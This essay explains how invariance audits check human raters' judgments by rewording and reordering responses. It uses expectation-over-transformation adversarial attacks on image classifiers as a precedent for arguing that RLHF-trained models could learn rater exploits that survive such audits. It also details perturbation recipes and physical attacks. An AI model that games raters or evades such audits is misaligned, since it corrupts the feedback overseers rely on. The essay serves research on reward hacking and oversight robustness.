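# Transformation-robust adversarial examples as a precedent for defeating invariance audits of human raters

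## Checking human ratings by rewording and reordering, and what an adversarial example is

Developers of language models pay people, called raters, to judge the models' responses, and use the verdicts to train and measure the models. An invariance audit checks those verdicts by showing raters the same content reworded or reordered and looking for verdicts that change. Researchers in image recognition once relied on a similar defence against pictures doctored to fool a computer. They altered each picture slightly before the computer classified it, hoping that the doctoring would stop working. In 2017 and 2018, attackers learned to make pictures that stay deceptive under all of these alterations. Their success is the basis for an argument that a model trained against an invariance audit should come to favour errors in raters' judgment that no rewording or reordering exposes.

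### How ratings become training

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters first compare pairs of responses or score single ones. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgments, and adjust the language model to maximize the predicted reward. The quality of a response affects training only through the raters' judgments.

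Training therefore reinforces any feature that raises a response's rating above what its quality deserves. Such a feature is an exploit. For example, if raters give long answers a few extra points whether or not the length adds anything, the reward model will reproduce that habit, and the language model's answers will grow longer. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the model needs no notion that raters exist. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested human raters on four candidate exploits: structure, jargon, length and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Rewording a response in plain English may remove its jargon, and an exploit that stops working after such a change is framing-dependent. Agreement with the user's mistaken opinion probably remains in any faithful paraphrase. If it still raises the rating under every change the audit makes, it is an invariant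 exploit.

People's opinions of a model can also change when the quality of its work does not. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models on three tasks, after a web page had described the model truthfully or as a stronger or weaker one. Before using it, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after people used the model but did not close, although the quality of the finished work depended only on the model's real capability. Participants rated the model as a whole rather than single responses, so these results are only indirectly relevant to training data.

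### The audit step by step

The auditor begins with a response and writes k versions of it that deserve the same verdict. For rating questions, Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but reject "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the longer question adds a criterion. When raters compare two responses, the simplest new version swaps their order. An audit's transformation family is the set of changes it may make, with their probabilities.

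Next, comparable groups of raters each judge one version. The groups are separate because a rater who sees two versions in a row may recognize the item and repeat the earlier verdict. In the middle-priced design that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, 10 to 15% of items come in two wordings, and different raters see different wordings. They point out that a gap between two groups may come from differences between the raters rather than the wording. Asking the same rater about both versions some days apart avoids this problem but costs more.

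Finally, the auditor compares the verdicts and flags the response if they vary more than ordinary rater noise, which can be large. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a single rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They suggest collecting repeated ratings of clear-cut items and setting the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference. Averaging over a group reduces the noise. If single ratings of a fixed text have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 25 raters has a standard error of 4, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 5.7. The auditor would then flag a gap of 15 points between two wordings, but not a gap of 5. An audit with many versions needs a stricter threshold, because ten versions make 45 pairs and a few of those will differ by chance.

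Ghafouri and colleagues propose removing flagged responses from the training data or giving them less weight. Evaluators already use a swap test to filter the verdicts of automated judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of a person. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) compared two systems on 500 cases, showed the judge each case twice with the order of the responses swapped, and counted a win only when the same system won both times. Every other outcome counted as a tie.

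The audit's main attraction is that nobody needs to know the correct verdict. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general rule. If some inputs stand in a relation P, and P implies that the true answers stand in a relation Q, then answers that violate Q include at least one mistake. Invariance is the simplest case, in which the inputs mean the same thing and the answers should therefore agree. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. People cannot grade its assessment of a single position, but a novice can see that rotating a board without pawns or castling should not change the assessment. In rare positions, a rotation or reflection moved the engine's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. A rater's score for a long technical answer can be similarly hard to grade, because there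 may be nobody available who knows what the score should have been.

One violation proves an error but doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Agreement proves much less, because a random sample can miss many violations. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with an algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions, they found up to nine times as many. A rater who gives every response 50 out of 100 will also pass any invariance audit.

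### Order and framing effects in people

An audit like this is useful because people's verdicts often depend on wording or order, even when they have long training in careful argument. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. One of their puzzles concerns a disease that will kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 for certain, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Half of the participants read how many people "will be saved" under each option, and half read how many "will die". Across this puzzle and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Among the other academics, the figures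 were 83% and 43%.

Each philosopher read a randomly assigned wording, so the two groups should have split about the same way if the wording had not affected their choices. The 47-point gap implies that at least about half of them would have chosen differently had they read the other version. An invariance audit would detect this effect.

The order of the cases also affected ratings. Participants rated the morality of diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five (Switch), and of pushing a man into its path to save the five (Push). The two acts got the same rating from 24% of participants when Switch came first and from 45% when Push came first. The experimenters told half of the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not detectably shrink the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise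 on these puzzles were no less affected.

One objection to the disease result is that the two wordings may not be equivalent. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "will die" to mean at least that many deaths, and so reasonably choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have the same effect whenever they appear, but preferences moved closer to an even split when a scenario came second, after a similar one in the opposite wording. The reply is fair, though they leave open that some other reading could make the pattern rational. Audit designers face the same doubt about whether any two versions are equivalent.

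Rating the harmfulness of requests to an AI system is closer to rating a chatbot than solving moral puzzles is. In one dataset, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in it that they judged to be equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person had rated both requests in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two phrasings of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Three pairs are a small sample, and without repeated ratings of identical requests, we can't tell how much of the 16.7% was noise.

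In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) showed 120 people factual claims whose truth was known, half of them true. Each claim appeared in its original wording or in one of five others, such as an emotional version or one that appealed to authority. Over 2,400 judgments, acceptance of false claims varied with the wording (p = 0.038), while acceptance of true claims did not reliably vary (p = 0.23). Participants answered "true" in 1,505 judgments, though the claim was true in only 1,200. Comparing answers across wordings can detect the variation, but it cannot measure how many false claims people believe under every wording.

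Order effects can also be small. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 human judgments of model answers in ten Indian languages, and repeated 10% of the pairs with the two answers swapped. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. Survey research would predict this contrast with the moral puzzles. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports from that literature that wording and order affect answers to questions of opinion more than answers to questions of fact. Choosing the better of two concrete answers is less open to the influence of wording and order, especially when one answer is plainly worse.

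### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misjudges it. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that a change too small to see was enough to alter the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a picture; in the panda's case, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts, the new label was "gibbon". The recipe fits on one line:

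x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the classifier's internal weights. J measures how wrong the classifier is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase J, and the attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases it. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the effects on J add up.

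The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) often uses a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 256 per pixel. Without a budget the problem is trivial, because an attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the classifier's weights and exactly how any defence works. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes in advance. With black-box access, the attacker can't see the weights or exact settings and has to use other information, such as the classifier's answers.

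In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows what the defence is and designs the attack to defeat it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to test every defence with adaptive attacks on the complete system. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, call security against an attacker who doesn't know that a defence exists "not useful", and point out that even a black-box attacker may know that one is in place.

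### The argument

With these terms the argument about raters takes four steps.

1. Some errors of judgment survive rewording and reordering.
2. Training rewards whatever raters rate highly and the audit lets through.
3. Training therefore favours the errors that survive.
4. Attacks on image classifiers show the same pattern.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of a usable gradient, in some cases by transforming each image at random. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They attacked the random transformations with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a single input to succeed on average across the whole family of transformations.

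Some errors survive these checks partly because a mistake that shifts the verdict on every version by the same amount leaves no difference to flag. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they call consistency necessary but not sufficient. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", for example, will look perfectly stable. The surplus of believed claims in the study by De Lima and colleagues may be an error of this kind. Only experiments can show how common such errors are among raters of model responses and how many points they are worth.

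The statement about what training rewards is partly supposition. RLHF does reward high ratings, but the statement also supposes that those ratings are filtered through an invariance audit. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this filtering but leave open whether it would improve the resulting reward models.

The claim that training will favour the errors that survive the audit is an inference. It is easy to write as a constrained maximisation, but it assumes that the model can find exploits that still work after rewording and reordering, and that these raise ratings more than honest improvement does. The image attacks support the claim only by analogy. In those attacks, a person set out to beat a known defence and could usually compute a gradient through the classifier, which nobody can do with a human rater.

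## Optimising one input against a whole family of transformations

Until mid-2017, there was good reason to think adversarial images were harmless in practice. An attacker computed the alteration for one exact grid of pixels, but a moving camera records a different grid in each frame. Experiments had shown that a new crop, distance or angle often restored the correct label.

### The evidence that a change of view was enough

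Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of cropping. For each photograph in a standard test set, they looked for the smallest alteration that would push the correct label out of a classifier's top five guesses. These alterations cut the accuracy of AlexNet, one of their three classifiers, from 78.4% to 0.5%. When they cropped the altered photographs to the object, accuracy rose to 78.0%. Those crops relied on a box that a person had drawn around the object, but crops that a program chose still raised accuracy to 70.8%.

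Their explanation is that a classifier trains on each kind of object at many sizes and positions, so it still recognises a cat after a crop. The alteration doesn't look like an object, and nothing in training teaches the classifier to respond to it the same way at a new size or position. If the score for a label is roughly linear near the original picture, the score after a crop T splits into two terms, w·T(x) + w·T(δ), where x is the picture, δ is the alteration and w is the classifier's local weights. Cropping leaves the first term almost unchanged and weakens the second.

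Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the cropping. When they computed alterations for already cropped pictures, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 1.8%. Shifting the crop slightly raised it to 76.8%. They concluded that a defender can always pick a different crop after the attacker has finished. An auditor who writes a new rewording of a response relies on the same reasoning.

Two features of the experiment made the defence look stronger than it was. The attack on the cropped pictures took account of only one crop. The attackers also used the smallest alteration that made the classifier mislabel each picture, so almost any weakening would undo it. Luo and colleagues needed alterations roughly five to eight times as large to still fool the classifier after a crop.

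Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, made a similar case about self-driving cars. They altered pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which both locates and names the objects in a scene. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stop working after printing and photographing. The rates for the three attacks were 78%, 32% and 51% at 0.5 metres, and 82%, 86% and 93% at 1.5 metres.

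Lu and colleagues also fixed altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified them. In one video it labelled an altered sign a sports ball for only two frames. They argued that a majority vote over many frames could protect a car from such errors. They thought adversarial images might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build examples that worked from most viewpoints.

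The percentages are rough, because at 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs. Moving further away also did not always weaken an attack. One attack on a separate traffic-sign classifier produced a coarser pattern that worked better at a distance, and its destruction rate fell from 70% at half a metre to 22% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern seems to have had a distance at which it worked best. That is unsurprising, because all three attacks optimised a single digital picture without accounting for changes in distance. The tests showed that a pattern doesn't automatically keep working when the distance changes, but they couldn't rule out designing one that does.

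### The averaged objective

Athalye (2017) replied about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI, and confirmed that ordinary attacks are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of just 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". He also showed an altered picture that kept its wrong label across a range of sizes. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method as EOT.

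It helps to begin with the ordinary attack. The attacker picks a wrong label ŷ, such as "desktop computer", and looks for an altered picture x′ to which the classifier gives that label. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a targeted attack, in contrast to one that accepts any wrong label. In symbols, the attacker tries to

maximise log P(ŷ | x′), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

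P(ŷ | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label when it sees x′, and ε is the perturbation budget. Nothing in this objective concerns what happens when the picture changes size or turns. EOT keeps the same budget and replaces the single probability with an average:

maximise E[log P(ŷ | t(x′))], with t drawn from T, subject to the same limit.

T is the transformation family, t is one transformation from it, and E is the average weighted by how likely each transformation is. The attacker produces one fixed picture x′, but the classifier only receives a transformed version, t(x′).

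The logarithm matters when success varies between views. Suppose one alteration gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.0001 in another, while a second alteration gives it 0.5 in both. The average probabilities are almost equal, at 0.495 and 0.5, but the average logarithms are about −4.6 and −0.7. The alteration that works moderately well in both views therefore scores much higher on the objective.

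A longer version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* from 2018 also changed how the attack measures the size of an alteration. A limit on each stored pixel makes sense for a flat picture. On a solid object, the attacker changes the colours of the surface, and the same change may look large from one side and be invisible from another. The 2018 version therefore compares the altered and original objects as a viewer would see them, after the transformation, and averages the distance over the family. It subtracts this expected distance from the objective as a penalty:

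maximise E[log P(ŷ | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂].

LAB is a way of coding colours so that pairs the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The number λ sets the attacker's penalty for each unit of visible change. Raising λ makes the alterations harder to notice but also less reliable, so they may fail in some views.

The remaining difficulty is computing the average, since a family of rotations and zooms has infinitely many members. Fortunately for the attacker, an average is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. As long as the chance of drawing each transformation doesn't depend on x′,

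∇E[log P(ŷ | t(x′))] = E[∇log P(ŷ | t(x′))].

The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few random transformations. An estimate from one small sample may point somewhat in the wrong direction, but the errors tend to cancel over hundreds of steps. The attacker also needs to work out how a small change in x′ affects the transformed picture, which is easy for rotation, zoom and brightness because they are smooth operations on the pixel values.

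The attack then runs as a loop.

1. Start with the original picture, so that x′ = x.
2. Draw K transformations at random from T and apply each of them to x′.
3. For each of the K results, compute the gradient of the target label's log probability with respect to the pixels of x′.
4. Average the K gradients and move x′ a small step in that direction.
5. Move any pixel that has gone beyond the budget back to the nearest allowed value.
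6. Return to step 2 with new random transformations, and stop when the target label wins reliably.

The penalised version works in the same way, except that the penalty takes over the job of step 5 in keeping the alteration small.

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye runs this loop on a picture of a cat, with "guacamole" as the target. An ordinary attack that can change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range succeeds on the upright picture but fails when he rotates it by 22.5 degrees. He then draws ten random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way at each of 300 optimisation steps, and the resulting picture keeps the label "guacamole" throughout that range. He also raises the pixel limit to 8/255, so the comparison is not quite even. The robust attack needs 3,000 gradient computations, compared with 100 for the ordinary one, but that is still little work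 for an attacker with a copy of the classifier.

Drawing new transformations at every step matters. Athalye and Sutskever tried to get a picture of a cat classified as an oil filter at every zoom level from 1× to 5×, using three methods with the same budget. The ordinary attack worked only at 1×. A second attack, optimised at 1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×, worked at those five levels but failed in between. Only EOT, which drew zoom levels at random from the whole range, produced a picture that worked throughout. A model trained against an audit with five fixed rewordings could similarly settle on exploits that survive those five but fail on a sixth, so the auditor could catch them with new wordings.

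### A two-pixel example

Even a two-pixel picture shows the main features of EOT. Suppose that changing the pixels by δ changes the classifier's score for the wrong label by w·δ, where w = (3, −1). The attacker may change each pixel by at most 1, and the only transformation is a swap of the two pixels, which happens half of the time.

An attacker who considers only the original view raises the first pixel and lowers the second. The change (1, −1) raises the score by 3 + 1 = 4. Swapping the pixels turns the change into (−1, 1), which lowers the score by 4, so the average gain across the two views is zero.

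EOT averages the two gradients instead. The gradient is (3, −1) in the original view and (−1, 3) after the swap, so the average is (1, 1). The best change is to raise both pixels by 1, which adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the score in either view. If the weights were w = (1, −1), the average gradient would be (0, 0), and no change could raise the score in both views, because any gain in one would be an equal loss in the other.

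| Weights w | Change δ | Original view | After the swap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | (1, −1) | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust change, which still works after the swap, raises the score by only half as much as the fragile change does in its one view. If the classifier changes its label only when the score rises by more than 3, the fragile change succeeds in that view, but the robust change fails in both. To succeed in both, the attacker would need to change each pixel by more than 1.5 instead of 1.

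The result also depends on how often the swap happens. If it happened only one time in ten, the fragile change (1, −1) would gain 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2 points on average, more than the 2 points from (1, 1), so EOT would select the fragile change even though it occasionally fails. The robust change is best only if the probability of a swap is between one quarter and three quarters. By the same arithmetic, an audit that seldom swaps the order of two responses might do little to discourage exploits that depend on order.

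An attacker who must succeed in every view can give more weight to the difficult transformations. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) treats EOT as the special case in which all transformations count equally, and adjusts the weights as the attack proceeds. On a standard dataset of small colour images, this improved a measure of success across groups of transformations by an average of 9.39% over EOT. This matters for audits that flag any response whose verdict changes, because an exploit with a high average success rate can still fail in one view.

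The example also bears on a question from the sceptics Lu, Sibai and colleagues, who asked in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017) why a network's errors should line up across viewpoints at all. Adversarial examples must be rare among natural pictures, because classifiers do well on ordinary tests. Lu and colleagues pictured them as thin tubes running through the space of all pictures. A pattern that keeps working as two viewing angles and the distance change would need a three-dimensional sheet of errors near the original picture. They allowed that training on many views might organise the errors in this way, but wanted stronger evidence.

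In the two-pixel case, the weights (3, −1) are the sum of (1, 1), which responds the same way before and after the swap, and (2, −2), whose response reverses. The classifier can recognise things regardless of pixel order only because of the (1, 1) part, which is also the part the robust attack uses. With weights of (1, −1), no attack could work in both pixel orders, but the classifier would also reverse its score for every ordinary picture when the pixels swap. For this kind of classifier, then, an attack can survive the swap exactly when correct recognition can. The parallel for raters would be that someone who recognises the same content in two wordings can also make the same mistake about both.

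Deep networks are not linear, and Luo and colleagues had found that alterations usually don't share the robustness of real objects. Only experiments could show whether a search would find the exceptions.

### Results on pictures and printed objects

The 2018 version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* tested the method on 1,000 pictures. Its transformation family combined zooms between 0.9× and 1.4×, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, small changes in brightness, random noise, and shifts to any position within the frame. Across 1,000 random transformations of each altered picture, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average.

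Solid objects are harder to attack because the attacker can change only the surface, not the picture that reaches the classifier. The experimenters therefore treated the viewing process as the transformation. A program rendered the object from any angle, at a range of distances and against various plain backgrounds, and the attack adjusted the surface colours to succeed on average over the resulting pictures. For 200 simulated objects, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average.

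They then 3D-printed two of their designs, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. For these, they widened the family of transformations to allow for conditions outside the simulation. Brightness could halve or double, each colour channel could shift separately, and noise could vary. The random colour shifts also covered the printer's colour errors.

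They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. When the classifier didn't give the target label, it often gave a similar one. The turtle's second most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery".

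These results answer the question Lu and colleagues raised in July 2017, at least for classifiers. The majority vote they proposed for cars would fail here, because the classifier labels most photographs of the turtle "rifle" and most photographs of the baseball "espresso".

A check that looks for changes in the label would do better than a vote. Two random photographs of the turtle would get different labels at least 30% of the time, and two of the baseball at least 55%. The check would also need a baseline rate of label changes for unaltered objects, since classifiers are inconsistent about those too. In the stop-sign tests, the detector found only 65% of the unaltered printed signs from half a metre. Still, the printed objects fool the classifier from most angles without being fully invariant, and an invariance audit tests for full invariance.

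The photographs also show only two objects, from viewpoints that people chose as they walked, so the percentages don't describe a random sample of possible views. The simulated results are better evidence of how often the attack works, though the printed objects better support the claim that it can work outside a computer.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that current models that handle both pictures and text remain vulnerable to adversarial changes in the picture, as the classifiers of 2017 were. Attackers also still use EOT. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an attack on three driving models averages its objective over only five random versions of each candidate pattern that differ slightly in position, brightness and contrast.

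### What limits the attack

Wider families generally require larger perturbations. According to the 2018 version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than surviving rotation, movement and zoom together, and solid objects usually need larger changes than flat pictures. Some of the paper's altered pictures are indistinguishable from the originals, and others have visible marks but still show a recognisable object. Lu and colleagues had already noticed that wider families need larger changes in the early cat pictures. The picture that survived changes of scale had slightly blurred fur, but they thought few people would miss the tampering in the one that survived both scale and rotation.

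By December 2017, the sceptics had built patterns that worked across views. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) collected videos of a camera approaching stop signs. They used frames from 12 videos to find one pattern that lowered the detector's average score for "stop sign", then tested it on held-out videos. Tiny changes were enough to fool the detector on a single picture, but a pattern that worked across views needed large, obvious ones. Adding a penalty for departing from a normal sign changed the pattern without making it subtle. All three final patterns worked when inserted digitally into videos. When the researchers printed the patterns and drove past them, two fooled the detector only occasionally, and the most extreme one did better. The results disproved the sceptics' earlier doubt that such patterns existed, but confirmed their claim that a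 change of view makes the attacker's task much harder.

As late as 2020, *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* described the trade-off between an attack's success and the range of transformations as uninvestigated. The trade-off matters for human raters too, because a wide enough audit might force exploits to become so blatant that raters notice them. This would happen only if exploits of human judgment also become more conspicuous as they have to survive more rewordings, and the image experiments can't show whether they do.

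EOT gives no guarantee about transformations outside the chosen family. The printed turtle kept its wrong label under very different lighting, even though the attack modelled lamps, cameras and printers only crudely. The experimenters could allow for these conditions because they knew roughly what to expect. A kind of transformation that the attacker left out may undo the deception, as Luo and colleagues found when they shifted a crop that the attacker had assumed would stay in place.

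No attack can survive some families of transformations. The 2018 version gives the example of replacing every pixel with a random value. This would defeat any attack, but it would also erase the cat in the image, so a defender could not use it. An auditor faces the same restriction, because an audit has to use equivalent versions. In the two-pixel example, weights of (1, −1) rule out an invariant attack for a different reason. The swap changes only the order of the pixels, but the classifier depends only on that order.

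## Perturbations that work on real objects and across many inputs

The colours on the printed turtle kept fooling the classifier as the camera moved, but they were computed for one object and one classifier. The method gives no reason to expect the same colours to disguise a dog or fool a classifier with different weights. An attacker who wants a pattern to work across some kind of variation has to average over that variation when computing it. In the table below, δ is the alteration, ŷ is the target label and P_f is the probability that classifier f assigns to ŷ.

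| What varies | What the attacker maximises | Counterpart for raters |
|---|---|---|
| The view of one input | The average over transformations t of log P_f(ŷ given t(x + δ)) | Rewordings and reorderings of one response |
| The input | The average over inputs x of log P_f(ŷ given x + δ) | Different prompts and responses |
| The model | The average over classifiers f of log P_f(ŷ given x + δ) | Different raters |

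A universal perturbation is a pattern that works on many inputs. Wiyatno and colleagues use "transferability" to mean success against models other than the one the attacker used. An invariance audit tests only for robustness across transformations.

### Printed photographs

Some altered pictures still fool a classifier after being photographed, even though the attack was not designed to withstand it. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a hand-held phone. Software then cropped each picture out of the photograph and passed it to the classifier. They compared three attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The fast attack takes one large step, as in the panda example. The basic iterative attack takes many small steps,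 and the least-likely attack takes small steps towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

Printing and photographing the pictures undid 12.5% of the fast attack's successes, 40.4% of the basic iterative attack's and 72.2% of the least-likely attack's, based on 102 randomly chosen pictures per attack. The iterative attacks make finer patterns, which a camera loses more easily.

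The experimenters then selected pictures on which the attack had succeeded in digital form with at least 80% confidence. Among these, the share undone fell to 5.1% for the fast attack but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the two iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks reach high confidence by fitting the exact pixel values closely. The fragile change in the two-pixel example had the same weakness. If exploits of human judgment behave similarly, those that earn the most under one wording may be among the first to fail under another.

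The kind of transformation also mattered. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the successes of the fast and basic iterative attacks, while blur, noise or image compression could undo 80 to 90% of the successes of the iterative attacks. Similarly, an audit could change a response in many ways without changing the feature that an exploit depends on.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* repeated the experiment in 2024, eight years later, and the simple attacks did worse. Printing destroyed the patterns from the fast attack and from a standard iterative one, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. Attacks that took the printer and camera into account often reduced its accuracy to zero. But they did poorly on the original digital files because they were optimised only for the photographed version, so an invariance audit would flag their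 patterns too.

### Eyeglasses and road signs

Printing is a harder obstacle when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first altered digital photographs of faces by an average of 1.7 steps per pixel and fooled a face-recognition network every time. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, which would have swamped the alteration.

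They therefore confined the pattern to the frames of a pair of glasses, where they could make large changes, and looked for the pattern r that would

minimise Σ loss(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r),

with the sum running over a set of photographs x of the wearer. The loss is low when the network gives the target's name. TV penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record badly, and NPS penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each penalty. The sum works like the average in EOT, except that real photographs supply most of the variation. Every photograph shows the same person, so success across the set doesn't mean that the frames would work on another face.

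Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair, and tested them against two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. When the aim was only to avoid recognition, the frames worked in 80 to 100% of the photographs. Impersonating a randomly chosen target was less reliable. Four of the six attempts worked in more than 87% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. One researcher needed larger frames to avoid recognition by the 10-person network. He was the only person with glasses in its training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues think the network had learned to associate glasses with him. All three posed in easy conditions, with a neutral expression and at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows.

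Attackers have less control over how a camera views a road sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worried that simulated transformations would miss some effects of real cameras and light. They optimised the perturbation over photographs of real signs, taken from many distances and angles, as well as simulated changes. They confined the pattern to patches that looked like graffiti or abstract art.

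They tested each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Their first classifier labeled a real stop sign with abstract stickers as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 positions, and one with stickers shaped like graffiti lettering at 10. They also filmed the sign with abstract stickers from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier labeled a similar sign as the chosen speed limit at 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

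The experimenters had trained both classifiers themselves, knew all the weights, and cropped each sign out of the picture by hand. With partly random crops, the share of answers matching the attackers' chosen label fell to about 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, though most of the remaining answers were also wrong. Lu and colleagues had reported that physical stop signs of this kind did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues limited their claim to classifiers, but added that they had since extended the attack to the detector YOLO.

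### One pattern for many inputs

Glasses and road signs tie the attacker to one face or one sign. A sticker that works in any scene removes this restriction. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant of EOT that also averages over pictures and positions:

maximise E[log P(ŷ given A(p, x, l, t))].

Here A pastes the patch p into picture x at location l after applying a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The patch can have any colours, so the attacker's main constraint is its size. In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, a classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the answer became "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They believe the patch exploits how classifiers learn to give one label to a picture with several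 things in it, which requires picking out the most prominent item, and that the patch is more prominent to the classifier than any real object.

A single faint pattern v can also change a classifier's answer on most photographs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that builds this pattern up one picture at a time.

1. Start with v = 0.
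2. Take a picture x. If v already changes its label, go on to the next picture.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest further change that would give x + v a new label, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the perturbation budget, bring it back to the nearest pattern within the budget.
5. Keep going through the pictures until v changes the labels of a large enough share of them.

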